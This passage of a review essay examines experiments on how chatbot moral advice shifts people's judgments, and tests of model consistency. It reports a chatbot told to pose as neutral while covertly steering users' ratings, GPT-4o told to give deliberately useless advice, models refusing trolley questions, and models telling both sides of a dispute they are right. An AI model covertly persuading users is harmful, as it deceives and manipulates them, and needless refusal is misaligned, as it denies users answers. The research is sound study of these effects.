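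Ikeda suggests that logical advice has little effect on judgments based on negative emotions, such as horror at pushing someone, and that Japanese participants may be particularly hard to persuade in such cases. The texts also differed, and by 2024 people had more experience with ChatGPT. Ikeda also analysed everyone who answered, rather than only those who could identify the advice. The switch result therefore shows that advice can change moral judgments without such exclusions. The footbridge result does not rule out that exclusions inflated the gap in the United States.

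The experiment also counts against the idea that people take advice mainly to escape distress. Pushing the stranger is presumably the most distressing of Ikeda's four problems, yet advice made no detectable difference there. Advice did affect a choice that few people would find distressing, whether to take 90,000 yen now or 100,000 yen in a year. Expert advice moved people's choices in both directions, and ChatGPT's advice moved them when it recommended waiting. Uncertainty may be a better explanation, since people without advice were evenly divided on both the switch and the money.

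People who find decisions difficult were more likely to report that the advice had changed their answer, while trust in AI made no difference. However, Ikeda counted people as influenced only if they said they would have chosen differently without the advice. The American experiments give good reason to doubt that people know this about themselves, so the result may reflect who admits to being influenced rather than who was actually influenced.

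### Later versions of ChatGPT

ChatGPT gave contradictory answers in 2022, but by the time Krügel and colleagues wrote up their second experiment, they reported that it reliably recognised the trolley problem and no longer took sides on it. This change affects how likely users are to receive contradictory advice from a chatbot, but not the findings about people, because the researchers could have written both pieces of advice themselves.

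A chatbot that declines to take sides in an ordinary conversation may still do so when someone demands a yes or no. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put both dilemmas to four OpenAI models in March 2026. The first version only named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Another described the situation in full, and a third asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. He used the same variations for the footbridge, with 100 requests for each version. These are the percentages of answers that endorsed the sacrifice in three of the models:

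| Model and dilemma | Named only | Described in full | Asked if permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini, switch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3, switch | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| o3, footbridge | 5% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o endorsed pulling the switch in only 14% of its answers, but it refused or gave no clear verdict in 69%, so it did not usually oppose pulling the switch. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training that reacts to requests for personal advice. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* used only the first version of the question and interpreted GPT-4o's low rate as a less utilitarian outlook. Himmelreich's results undermine that conclusion, because all four models were almost uniformly utilitarian on the switch dilemma once the question described the situation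 or asked about permissibility.

The footbridge results of the two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, resemble the original inconsistency more closely, although refusals again account for part of the variation. Some of the changes are also defensible, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. A model that answers those two questions differently is not necessarily contradicting itself. It is harder to defend giving different answers depending on whether the user names the dilemma or describes it.

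Even with the same wording, settings and model version, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the switch 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% on 14 March. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed something in the software around the model, such as its safety filters. Users would have no way of noticing such a change.

### Sensitivity to wording in less familiar dilemmas

Developers can train a chatbot to handle a famous thought experiment like the trolley problem, but few users ask about it. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reported the errors in less famous dilemmas that Dolan described in 2025. The study compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the common good.

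In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. This preference is a bias only if doing harm is no worse than allowing it, which many deontologists would deny. The tendency to answer "no" is much harder to justify, because a model that answers "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" has recommended both keeping quiet and reporting. In an abstract of the preprint, Cheung, Maier and Lieder list GPT-4o as an exception to this tendency.

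People did not show the same pattern in a second study, in which 474 participants answered reworded dilemmas. A third study found both biases again in everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where users ask whether they have behaved badly. In the last study, a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers had trained as a chatbot showed strong biases, while the version without that training did not. Maier told Dolan that training models to behave in ways that companies and users like seems to have created the problem. The researchers did not test whether the biased advice would sway anyone.

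Models' answers can also depend on details that don't affect a question's meaning. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgments of LLMs do not hold up.

### Tests of consistency in 2026

More recent tests suggest that simple rewording is no longer the main problem. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten pairs of moral scenarios that differed only in wording. Each model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine pairs, with or without extra time to reason. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and Madur wrote the scenarios himself. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026)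 reports a similar result from a larger test of four models on 262 rewritten questions, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. No model's choices shifted reliably, though the paper cautions that other kinds of rewording might have an effect.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) finds that a model can give stable answers when researchers paraphrase a question or reorder its instructions, but change its moral stance when they state a proposal negatively rather than positively. A test that only swaps in synonyms would miss this problem, which resembles the one Cheung and colleagues found.

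The largest of these tests used 2,939 conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?". In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models from 2024 and 2025 decide who was at fault, then edited the accounts without changing the conflict itself. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than noise, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the same question was simply repeated. Retelling the story from a different point of view, or without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3% of verdicts.

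The format of the request mattered even more. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, or moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt, reduced agreement between versions to 67.6%. Some of the changes in verdict would make little practical difference, because the models had five verdicts to choose from, and moving from "the other person is at fault" to "no one is at fault" still clears the narrator. But someone asking for advice has no reason to expect the verdict to depend on whether the chatbot explains itself first.

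Making a model more consistent in one respect doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained by having it reward its own moral arguments. In ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. The trained model also gave more direct advice and hedged less. But when the researchers told the same dispute from each person's side, it sided with the narrator both times in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before training. Two flatmates who each asked it about the same argument could therefore both be told confidently that they were right.

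## Advice on everyday dilemmas with good, bad or no reasons

In three experiments with participants in the United Kingdom, Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas instead of sacrificial ones. They tested whether AI advice would shift people's judgments and, if so, whether people were weighing the reasons or deferring to the AI.

The dilemmas come from a scale of 40 short scenarios, each with an altruistic and a selfish option, in *Decision-making in everyday moral conflict situations* (Singer, Kreuzpointner and colleagues, 2019). In one, someone is selling a car whose radiator urgently needs replacing, and a buyer who hasn't noticed offers a good price in cash. In another, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 but could now get $300 for it online.

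### The same advice from ChatGPT and a philosopher

For Study 1, GPT-4o wrote two four-sentence passages about each of six dilemmas, one supporting each option. In the laptop dilemma, the selfish passage listed uses for the extra $100 and said the uncle would understand, while the altruistic passage said keeping the promise would strengthen the relationship and bring more joy than the money. Each of the 189 participants received either altruistic or selfish advice throughout, labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from Frederick Shields, a man with a doctorate in philosophy.

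Participants who read altruistic advice gave more altruistic answers on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic). The published coefficients imply a gap of about 13 or 15 points, depending on the label.

The label made no significant difference, but the study was too small to rule out a difference almost as large as the effect of the advice. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two gaps runs from about 9 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

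Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, but only by 57.6 to 51.1 on a 100-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also found him more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic, though not when it was selfish. The recommendation mattered far more than the label, since advisors scored 73.0 for reliability when their advice was altruistic and 34.7 when it was selfish. Even if trust had a sizeable effect on influence, so small a gap between the human and the AI would be unlikely to produce a detectable difference in influence in a sample of 189.

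Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, used 20 dilemmas from the same scale with two samples totalling 754 people, and likewise found little overall difference between human and AI advice. In the ten dilemmas about strangers, however, people followed altruistic advice more often when it came from a human. This difference did not appear in the ten about friends and relatives, so it may be due to chance. Still, Shields also had his advantage in trustworthiness when the advice was altruistic.

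### An advisor with a record of absurd answers

Study 2 better tests whether an advisor's reputation matters, because it gave participants much stronger reasons to think well or badly of the advisor. The 490 participants first judged either the laptop or the used-car dilemma, mixed in with five others. Next they helped test "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o. They twice asked it about a problem of their choice, then read its advice on one of the other dilemmas.

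The researchers had instructed the model to be very useful to half the participants and to give the rest advice that only looked useful. When one participant in the second group asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, AdviceAI recommended choosing an anthem for the project, holding daily interpretive dance sessions and keeping at least three varieties of potted plant.

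Participants then saw their original dilemma again, with one of the passages from Study 1 presented as AdviceAI's latest answer. The passage was equally sensible whatever AdviceAI had said before. These are the average changes in judgment, calculated from the published coefficients:

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish | 24 points |
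| Absurd | 11 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish | 29 points |

After AdviceAI's first two answers, participants rated the quality of its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50 if the answers were absurd, and at 38 if they were useful. Yet its later advice influenced participants who had seen absurd answers at least as much as those who had seen useful ones. The confidence interval for the effect of a good record on the gap runs from a decrease of about 15 points to an increase of 5. Since the gap was at least 24 points, Study 2 is fairly strong evidence that the record mattered little. At the end, participants who had seen useful answers said they were more willing to follow AdviceAI's advice, although they had not followed it any more closely than the others.

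Participants may have had good reason to ignore AdviceAI's record. Its bad answers were easy to spot, so someone who then read four coherent sentences about the laptop could tell that this answer was not one of them. Participants seem to have reasoned this way, since their rating of the absurd version had risen from −33 to about 1 by the end of the study. A harder test would give the advisor a record of plausible answers that later turned out to be wrong. A sensible-looking answer would then offer little reassurance, and the record would be the best evidence available.

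*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that many people keep following an AI assistant's advice even after they judge it unreliable. In one experiment, participants who received feedback came to rate an unhelpful assistant at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but they still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Some of those choices may have matched the advice by coincidence. In another experiment, which used human advisors, participants' estimates of how often each advisor erred followed the advisors' actual records, but their reliance on the advice did not. This failure to act on an advisor's record is therefore probably not specific to AI.

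### Sensible reasons, no reasons and talking squirrels

Study 2's results had two possible explanations. Participants might have found the reasons in the advice convincing, regardless of what they thought of AdviceAI, or they might have followed the recommendation because it looked competent. Study 3 varied the reasons to try to distinguish between these explanations. All 663 participants used the useful version of AdviceAI and then received advice to choose the selfish option.

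One group read the same passage as before, with sensible reasons. A second read a recommendation without reasons, to "pursue the choice where you sell the laptop for more money", followed by a restatement of the dilemma to match the length of the other passages. A third read that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, that aliens might abduct the seller as a reward for shrewdness, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the sale.

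Without reasons, the recommendation moved judgments 6.9 points toward the selfish option. With sensible reasons, the shift was about 9.9 points (calculated from the averages for the two groups combined). These two shifts did not differ significantly. With absurd reasons, judgments moved 6.9 points the other way, toward keeping the promise.

Landes and colleagues propose that people check each answer for obvious faults and defer to it if it "seems good enough". They reach this explanation by ruling out others. People did not seem to follow the advice out of respect for the advisor, since neither the advisor's label nor its record changed the advice's influence. Nor did the reasons seem to convince them, since a recommendation without reasons worked about as well. But people were not following blindly either, because the reasons about squirrels made the advice less influential.

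Landes and colleagues compare this to how people use an LLM to write computer code or a low-stakes email. People check that nothing is obviously wrong, without forming their own opinion about whether the result will work. Psychologists describe people as "cognitive misers", who save mental effort unless something, such as a mention of a sentient laptop, alerts them to a problem.

The absurd passage also helps rule out simple anchoring. It called selling for $300 "definitely the best option", which endorsed the sale more strongly than the bare recommendation did. If mentioning an option were enough to make people favour it, the absurd passage should have worked as well.

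### The evidence that reasons made no difference

The conclusion depends heavily on comparing advice that gave sensible reasons with advice that gave none. The difference was about 3 points, with a confidence interval from roughly −1 to 7. The reasons may therefore have added nothing or doubled the recommendation's effect. The study had enough participants to detect a moderate difference, but it did not show that the two kinds of advice were equally persuasive, which is what Landes and colleagues say.

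The case made by Landes and colleagues is stronger alongside the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, who found that advice on the footbridge dilemma was no more influential when it came with an argument. Two null results on very different dilemmas make it less likely that either study missed a large effect. Landes and colleagues also improved on Krügel and colleagues' design by making the passages similar in length, so that none could seem more thorough just because it was longer.

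### Reasons that participants already had

Even if including reasons made no difference, participants may not have been deferring to the advice. Anyone who reads the laptop dilemma knows that someone might sell to the stranger to get another $100. The sensible passage described the same $100 as a fair market opportunity and suggested spending it on technology or education. A participant who read only the recommendation could have reconsidered the money, decided that it mattered more than he had first assumed, and changed his answer for his own reason.

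The bare recommendation, to sell the laptop "for more money", also contained a reason. The restatement that followed was less neutral than the researchers intended. It described the uncle's offer as a "financial transaction" and the online price as "a new opportunity". This wording makes a broken promise sound like ordinary business and may have worked as a mild argument for selling.

This problem is hard to avoid in Study 3 because it tested only selfish advice, and the case for self-interest rarely needs explaining. Landes and colleagues chose selfish advice because it had produced the larger shifts in Study 2. People may also respond to selfish advice for a reason that has little to do with deference. Someone who wants the extra $100 but feels guilty about his uncle might be glad of permission to take it, with or without an argument. Testing altruistic advice would help to check this,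 because few people need permission to keep a promise.

A clearer test of deference would use a dilemma in which the important consideration is not obvious. Suppose the uncle had already turned down another laptop because of the promise, and only some participants learned this from the advice. If they changed their judgments no more than people who were simply told to keep the promise, it would be much harder to believe that everyone was weighing reasons. Landes and colleagues suggest studying medical ethics, where they expect complex cases to make people more likely to defer. Participants would also find it harder to think of the reasons themselves.

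It is also conceptually odd to say that the participants in Study 2 adopted a view because AdviceAI held it, since they were as influenced by an advisor that had prescribed interpretive dance as by one that had been consistently helpful. Landes and colleagues allow that people may defer to the advice rather than to the advisor. That describes the results better, but deferring to advice is less like ordinary deference, such as believing a physicist about states of matter because she is a physicist.

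### Answering the same question twice

Another gap in the argument is that nobody in Study 3 answered the dilemma twice without advice. The effect of each kind of advice depends on how far judgments would have moved anyway:

| Change without advice | Effect of sensible reasons | Effect of no reasons | Effect of absurd reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points more selfish | 5 points more selfish | 2 points more selfish | 12 points more altruistic |
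| None | 10 points more selfish | 7 points more selfish | 7 points more altruistic |
| 7 points more altruistic | 17 points more selfish | 14 points more selfish | None |

The three rows fit the measured changes equally well. The middle row is how Landes and colleagues interpret their results. In the top row, the recommendation alone had almost no effect, and the sensible reasons accounted for most of the persuasion. In the bottom row, people ignored the absurd advice and became more altruistic on their own, so the advice didn't backfire.

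In Study 2, selfish advice moved people further than altruistic advice did, which hints at a drift toward the selfish option. If the two kinds of advice were equally persuasive, people would have become about 3 to 6 points more selfish without any advice, which is close to the top row. But the imbalance may instead have arisen because people had more room to move in the selfish direction. In Study 3, participants in the groups given sensible reasons or none started at an average of 25. If those in Study 2 started in a similar place, they could have become about 25 points more altruistic or 75 points more selfish.

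Wolff included a no-advice group, and his results make it unlikely that the shifts were only drift. His coefficients imply that in a typical dilemma about 37% of people chose the selfish option without advice, 31% after altruistic AI advice and about half after selfish AI advice. Everyday judgments therefore respond to advice in both directions. But Wolff did not compare advice with and without reasons, so his results cannot show how much of the effect comes from the recommendation alone.

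People asked the same question twice may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make all the advice look weaker than it is. For this reason, Singer and colleagues advised against retesting people with identical dilemmas, and divided their scale into two matched sets so that researchers wouldn't have to. Switching to a different dilemma would avoid the problem, but researchers couldn't then see how a person's view of one dilemma had changed.

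### The backlash against absurd advice

The researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would push people toward the altruistic option, and they advise caution because they did not preregister this result. The difference of about 14 points between the group that read absurd reasons and the group that read none is highly significant, and it does not depend on how people would have answered without advice. It is less certain whether the absurd advice repelled people or merely failed to persuade them.

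If the advice did repel participants, they may have inferred that the case for selling must be weak if this was the best AdviceAI could do. They may also have moved away from the advice to show their disapproval, since they believed they were there to rate the chatbot's answers. Neither reaction would mean that they had thought harder about the promise.

The absurd passage also shows little about how bad a reason has to be before people notice. Chatbots that people use for advice are unlikely to give reasons about squirrels. A subtle error stated as confidently as a good argument would be more worrying, such as a claim that a promise to a relative doesn't count because it isn't a contract. Study 3 shows that a recommendation without reasons can seem good enough and that one with ridiculous reasons doesn't, but almost all bad moral advice falls between the two.

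People may also scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, according to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). Most participants in Study 3 leaned toward the altruistic option and then received selfish advice, so many had a motive to look for faults in it. Someone who already wanted to sell the laptop for $300 might be more forgiving of a weak argument for doing so.

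### Participants' own accounts

After the final question in Study 3, participants rated several statements about how the advice had affected them. Most said it had not affected their answer. They also rejected the idea that AdviceAI's recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answer, which they would have to accept, at least implicitly, if they were deferring.

Landes and colleagues conclude that such reports are a poor guide to persuasion. People who read sensible reasons were more likely than people who read none to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their judgments did not shift significantly further. They also rated AdviceAI as more trustworthy and its advice as better.

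The reports could also be more accurate than this suggests. The average shift would still be 7 points if one person in five moved 35 points and the rest didn't move at all. In that case, four in five would be right to say that the advice had not affected them. The changes varied widely compared with their average, so something like this is quite possible.

The three groups also agreed equally with the statement that they would have answered the same way regardless of the recommendation. This is unsurprising, because they had moved by similar amounts on average, though in different directions, and the statement isn't about direction. The before-and-after design lets researchers check more directly by comparing each person's claim with how far their slider moved.

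Participants said the recommendation itself was not the reason for their answer. That doesn't settle whether they deferred to it. If they were right, they may have been weighing the dilemma for themselves, as the rival explanation holds, but the trolley experiments give good grounds for doubting that people know why they answered as they did.

### The size of the influence

Landes and colleagues describe the advice's influence as far from overriding. In Study 3, participants' average judgment fell from 25.3 to 16.9, about a quarter of a standard deviation, after they read the recommendation alone or with sensible reasons. They still leaned toward keeping the promise, but somewhat less strongly.

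If the advice to sell the laptop means the selfish end of the slider, participants given sensible reasons moved about 13% of the way toward it. People estimating numbers usually move about a third to a half of the way toward someone else's answer. This suggests that people gave the AI's moral advice less weight than they give advice about quantities, but the comparison is rough because advice to sell need not mean that the case for selling is overwhelming.

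In Study 2, people moved toward the advice by only about 13 points on average. The study's average change of 18.5 points suggests a stronger influence, but it seems to count movement in either direction. The same selfish passages from the same useful advisor moved people 18 points in Study 2 and 10 in Study 3, a difference that chance alone would not easily produce. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain even for these two dilemmas.

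The effect of the advice was probably smaller for everyday dilemmas in general. In Study 1, advice labelled as coming from ChatGPT had a detectable effect in only three of the six dilemmas, even by a lenient test. Landes and colleagues kept the laptop and used car dilemmas for the later studies because advice had worked best in them, and dropped the third because it would have needed too large a sample. That was a sensible way to study how advice persuades people, but it means the results of Studies 2 and 3 come from dilemmas in which people were unusually persuadable.

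The participants were also unusual in that all of them had agreed on Prolific to take part in studies that might deceive them. They may be more suspicious of what they read, or more used to doing what they think researchers want. Landes and colleagues expect stronger effects in countries where people think better of AI. They also suspect that the effects they found would fade quickly, because people who adopt a view without absorbing the reasons for it have little to support it later. None of the three studies followed up with participants or asked them to give up money to keep a promise.

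## Changed judgments after chatbot conversations and counterarguments

In the trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues, participants judged the dilemma once, after reading the advice. But people who consult a chatbot about a moral problem often already have an opinion, which the chatbot may dispute. In several studies from 2026, participants therefore gave a judgment before an AI challenged it. The AI only gave advice in some of these studies, but in others the researchers told a chatbot to change participants' minds, so those results are about persuasion as much as advice.

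### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

In a 2026 preprint, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people at the University of Hong Kong (average age 23) talk to a chatbot about other people's bad behaviour. In each of eight rounds, participants read about an event, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. They rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved. They rated the event again after a five-minute conversation with the chatbot, and 47 of them rated the events a third time about two weeks later.

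In four of the rounds, the conversation was about the event. The researchers told the chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a neutral position, but also to "subtly influence" the participant's rating without revealing the direction. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating factors, such as the pressure the person was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot raised foreseeable harms and duties the person had neglected. In the other four rounds, a control chatbot discussed neutral topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

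| Average immorality rating | Before | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row has fewer people because the others never gave a rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for a stricter view. The changes in both directions were statistically significant immediately and after two weeks. The control ratings did not change significantly.

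### The size of the effects

The abstract reports effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, here the change in the average rating divided by a standard deviation) of 0.74 to 1.58 right after the conversation and 1.04 to 2.07 two weeks later, though the main text gives the largest value as 2.27. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.58 means the average rating after the conversation is higher than about 94% of the ratings before it. Very few five-minute interventions in psychology have effects that large.

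The paper's averages and standard deviations imply smaller effects than the published ones. The stricter ratings rose by 1.25 points, and their standard deviations were 0.90 before the conversation and 1.63 after it. Dividing the rise by the pooled standard deviation gives a *d* of about 0.95. The two-week ratings give the same value, so the effect did not strengthen over time, contrary to the paper's claim. For the lenient ratings of all 47 people, the values are about 0.6 and 0.7, compared with the published 0.83 and 1.05.

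Even these values are large partly because of how the groups were formed. Everyone in the first row started with a low rating, so their first ratings were unusually similar, and a small standard deviation makes *d* bigger. In the pilot study, where people rated each event without being selected by their ratings, the standard deviation was typically about 2.4 points. Relative to that spread, the chatbot moved people about half a standard deviation toward strictness and a fifth of one toward leniency.

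Statistically significant effects from small samples also tend to be exaggerated. With 26 people, the average change has to be at least 0.4 times the standard deviation of the individual changes to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect were half that size, the result would usually not be significant, and any significant estimate would be at least twice the true effect. A rough calculation from the published results gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 1.9 points for the immediate shift toward strictness. The chatbot probably changed people's ratings, but only a much larger replication could establish by how much.

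### Persistence after two weeks

The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway because of regression to the mean. For example, someone who rates an event 8 may have been in a severe mood, and will probably give a slightly lower rating next time. Teng and colleagues tested for this by separating the control ratings that started above 5 from those that started below it. Neither group changed significantly during the session, and the chatbot's effect remained significant by comparison (*p* = .008 toward strictness, *p* = .045 toward leniency), so regression does not explain the immediate changes.

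It may explain part of what remained two weeks later. By then the high control ratings had fallen significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues interpret this as persistence, but the control ratings were also moving closer to the lowered ones. A better test would compare how much each group's ratings changed from first to last, which the paper does not report.

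The control conversations were also unrelated to the event. Discussing a teacher's behaviour for five minutes might make people's views of it more moderate even if the chatbot doesn't argue for a side. A chatbot that discussed the event neutrally would have been a better control.

Landes and colleagues expected the effects of their advice to fade quickly. A lasting shift in Hong Kong need not contradict this, because the participants there spent five minutes discussing reasons. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI may influence people for longer than humans do, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions lasts no more than three days. But none of their participants discussed the events with a human, and learning what a group thinks is very different from having a conversation.

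### Punishment and awareness

The results for punishment were mixed, although the abstract says that the effects did not extend to it. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average punishment rating rose from 3.23 to 3.94 immediately and to 4.25 after two weeks, but only the change over the full two weeks was significant. When the chatbot argued for leniency, punishment ratings hardly changed. With so few participants, the lack of a significant immediate rise is weak evidence that the chatbot changed moral judgments without affecting punishment.

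The abstract also says that participants were unaware of the persuasive intent. The researchers inferred this because participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But someone can like a chatbot, find it convincing and still notice that it is trying to change their mind. The researchers could have asked participants at the end what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

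### Counterarguments to younger and older adults

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) openly challenged people's moral judgments. They had 130 participants in Japan judge the switch and footbridge dilemmas on a scale from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). An experimenter then reminded participants of each answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a counterargument to it. Participants read the counterargument aloud and judged the dilemma again.

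GPT-4o had written the counterarguments in advance, giving logical objections from five perspectives. It was therefore arguing for an assigned side, like the chatbot in Hong Kong, but it made no pretence of neutrality and could not respond to what participants said. These are the percentages who moved from one half of the scale to the other:

| Dilemma | Aged 19–28 (56 people) | Aged 65–83 (74 people) | Everyone |
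|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23.2% | 39.2% | 32.3% |
| Footbridge | 32.1% | 40.5% | 36.9% |

Reversals were not significantly more common in one dilemma than the other. Tamura and colleagues had expected more in the switch dilemma, because people's objection to pushing the stranger off the footbridge is thought to be more emotional. Yet 48 people reversed their judgment of the footbridge dilemma, and only 35 had initially approved of pushing him, so at least 13 of the 95 who had opposed it must have come to approve. Ikeda, also in Japan, had found no detectable effect of advice on this dilemma, though his participants did not have to read an argument aloud in front of an experimenter.

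The age difference in reversals was not significant either (*p* = .08), but the study was too small to settle the question. It could reliably detect a difference only if one group's odds of reversing were at least about 3.5 times the other's, and in the switch dilemma older participants' odds were about twice those of younger participants. Older participants did move significantly further along the scale in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma.

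Age itself may not be the cause. Only 12% of the older participants had used an LLM before, compared with 84% of the younger ones, so the older group may have been reacting to an unfamiliar technology. In the footbridge dilemma, older people who reversed their judgment scored lower on nine of the ten parts of an intelligence test than those who did not. Tamura and colleagues suggest that they may have relied on ChatGPT for some of their thinking. They also point out that the dilemmas have no agreed answer, so changing one's mind is not necessarily a mistake.

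People were more likely to reverse their judgment if they found the dilemma difficult or, in the switch dilemma, if they were less confident. Trust in AI and experience with LLMs made no significant difference. These results support Ikeda's findings on difficulty and trust, and are stronger evidence because Tamura and colleagues observed the changes instead of asking people whether the advice had influenced them.

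It is less clear how many reversals the counterarguments caused, because no group judged the dilemmas twice without a counterargument, and a change from 3 ("somewhat inappropriate") to 4 ("somewhat appropriate") counted as a reversal. Tamura and colleagues argue that the rates are impressive because people usually give other people's advice a weight of only 20% to 30%, but that weight cannot be compared with the percentage of people who change sides.

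### Reversals after two sentences of advice

Brief advice changed fewer minds. In the last of the four studies in Wolff's dissertation, 356 people recruited through the University of Regensburg chose between two options in four dilemmas. They then read two sentences recommending one of the options and used a slider to show which they would now choose. A label attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an earlier participant, shown with a portrait. The researchers picked the recommended option at random, so the advice was not designed to oppose the person's first choice.

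When the advice opposed their first choice, 15% of people reversed it. The rate depended on which way the advice pointed:

| Dilemma | Followed altruistic advice or advice against the sacrifice | Followed selfish advice or advice for the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 32% of 31 people | 5% of 103 |
| Second sacrificial dilemma | 13% of 52 | 13% of 91 |
| Helping a neighbour | 35% of 48 | 11% of 97 |
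| Giving to a homeless man | 25% of 57 | 10% of 90 |

In three of the dilemmas, people changed their judgments more often when the advice favored the more socially approved answer. Wolff suggests that such advice gives people a respectable reason to reconsider, while advice to be selfish is easy to dismiss. But people who chose the less popular option may also have been less sure of their answer. Participants did not rate their confidence before reading the advice, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

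Some participants received advice that supported their choice. In the everyday dilemmas, Wolff's statistical model estimates that 93% of people who had chosen the selfish option kept that choice after supportive advice, compared with 76% after opposing advice. The opposing advice therefore probably caused most of the reversals among people who had chosen selfishly. For people who had chosen the altruistic option, the figures were 97% and 95%. The model for the sacrificial dilemmas is much less reliable. It estimates the chance of a reversal at below 1%, but 34 of the 277 people (12%) who received opposing advice in those dilemmas reversed their choice.

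Wolff also claims that people's slider answers moved toward the advice even when they did not change sides. His analysis can't show this, because it includes only people whose advice opposed their first choice. Everyone who received selfish advice had first chosen the altruistic option, and vice versa, so the two groups would have given different slider answers even if they had ignored the advice. Participants also gave no slider answer before the advice, so their change can't be measured.

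### Conformity to an AI that gives reasons

People may also change their answers when no one advises them or argues with them. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people would often give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after hearing everyone else in the room give it. Venerina, Koch and colleagues adapted this experiment to moral dilemmas in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a preprint from the neuroscience laboratory of Sberbank, a Russian bank.

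The 165 participants faced 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. A control group answered them alone. The others first heard scripted answers that went against generally accepted moral norms in 12 of the dilemmas. One group heard these on a video call from people who were secretly working with the researchers. The other two groups thought they were hearing an AI, but an assistant was playing recordings of a robotic voice. One of these groups heard only the answers, and the other also heard one or two sentences of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. Participants did not record a judgment beforehand, so the study cannot show who changed their mind.

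The researchers measured how far each participant's answers were from reference answers, with lower scores meaning more conformity. The average was 1.56 with the AI that gave only brief answers, 1.23 with the AI that explained its answers, and 1.12 with the human majority. The explanations made a large difference (*d* = 0.80), but the gap between the AI that explained its answers and the human majority was not significant.

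Venerina and colleagues call the AI and the human majority "functionally equivalent", but each group had only about 41 people. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in influence runs from 0.1 points in the AI's favour to 0.3 points in the human majority's. The human majority could therefore still have had considerably more influence, since 0.3 points is about as large as the effect of adding explanations.

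The paper's description of the measure is also confusing. It says the reference answers came from the control group but treats agreement with them as conformity, even though the scripted answers were supposed to contradict that group. This may only be poor wording, since interviews with participants fit the researchers' interpretation. The paper also doesn't report a test of any of the three groups against the control group, so it is unclear how far the AI moved people from the answers they would have given alone.

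Participants gave each answer aloud and then wrote it on a private form. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the one that didn't. Many people had apparently agreed aloud with the majority to avoid standing out. One participant in the brief-answer group said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

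The AI's influence seems to have been more private than the human majority's. The paper does not make clear whether the conformity scores come from the spoken answers. If they do, the AI that gave reasons may have changed more people's actual opinions than the majority did. Venerina and colleagues suggest that these changes could outlast the experiment, but they did not follow up with participants.

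### When reasons matter

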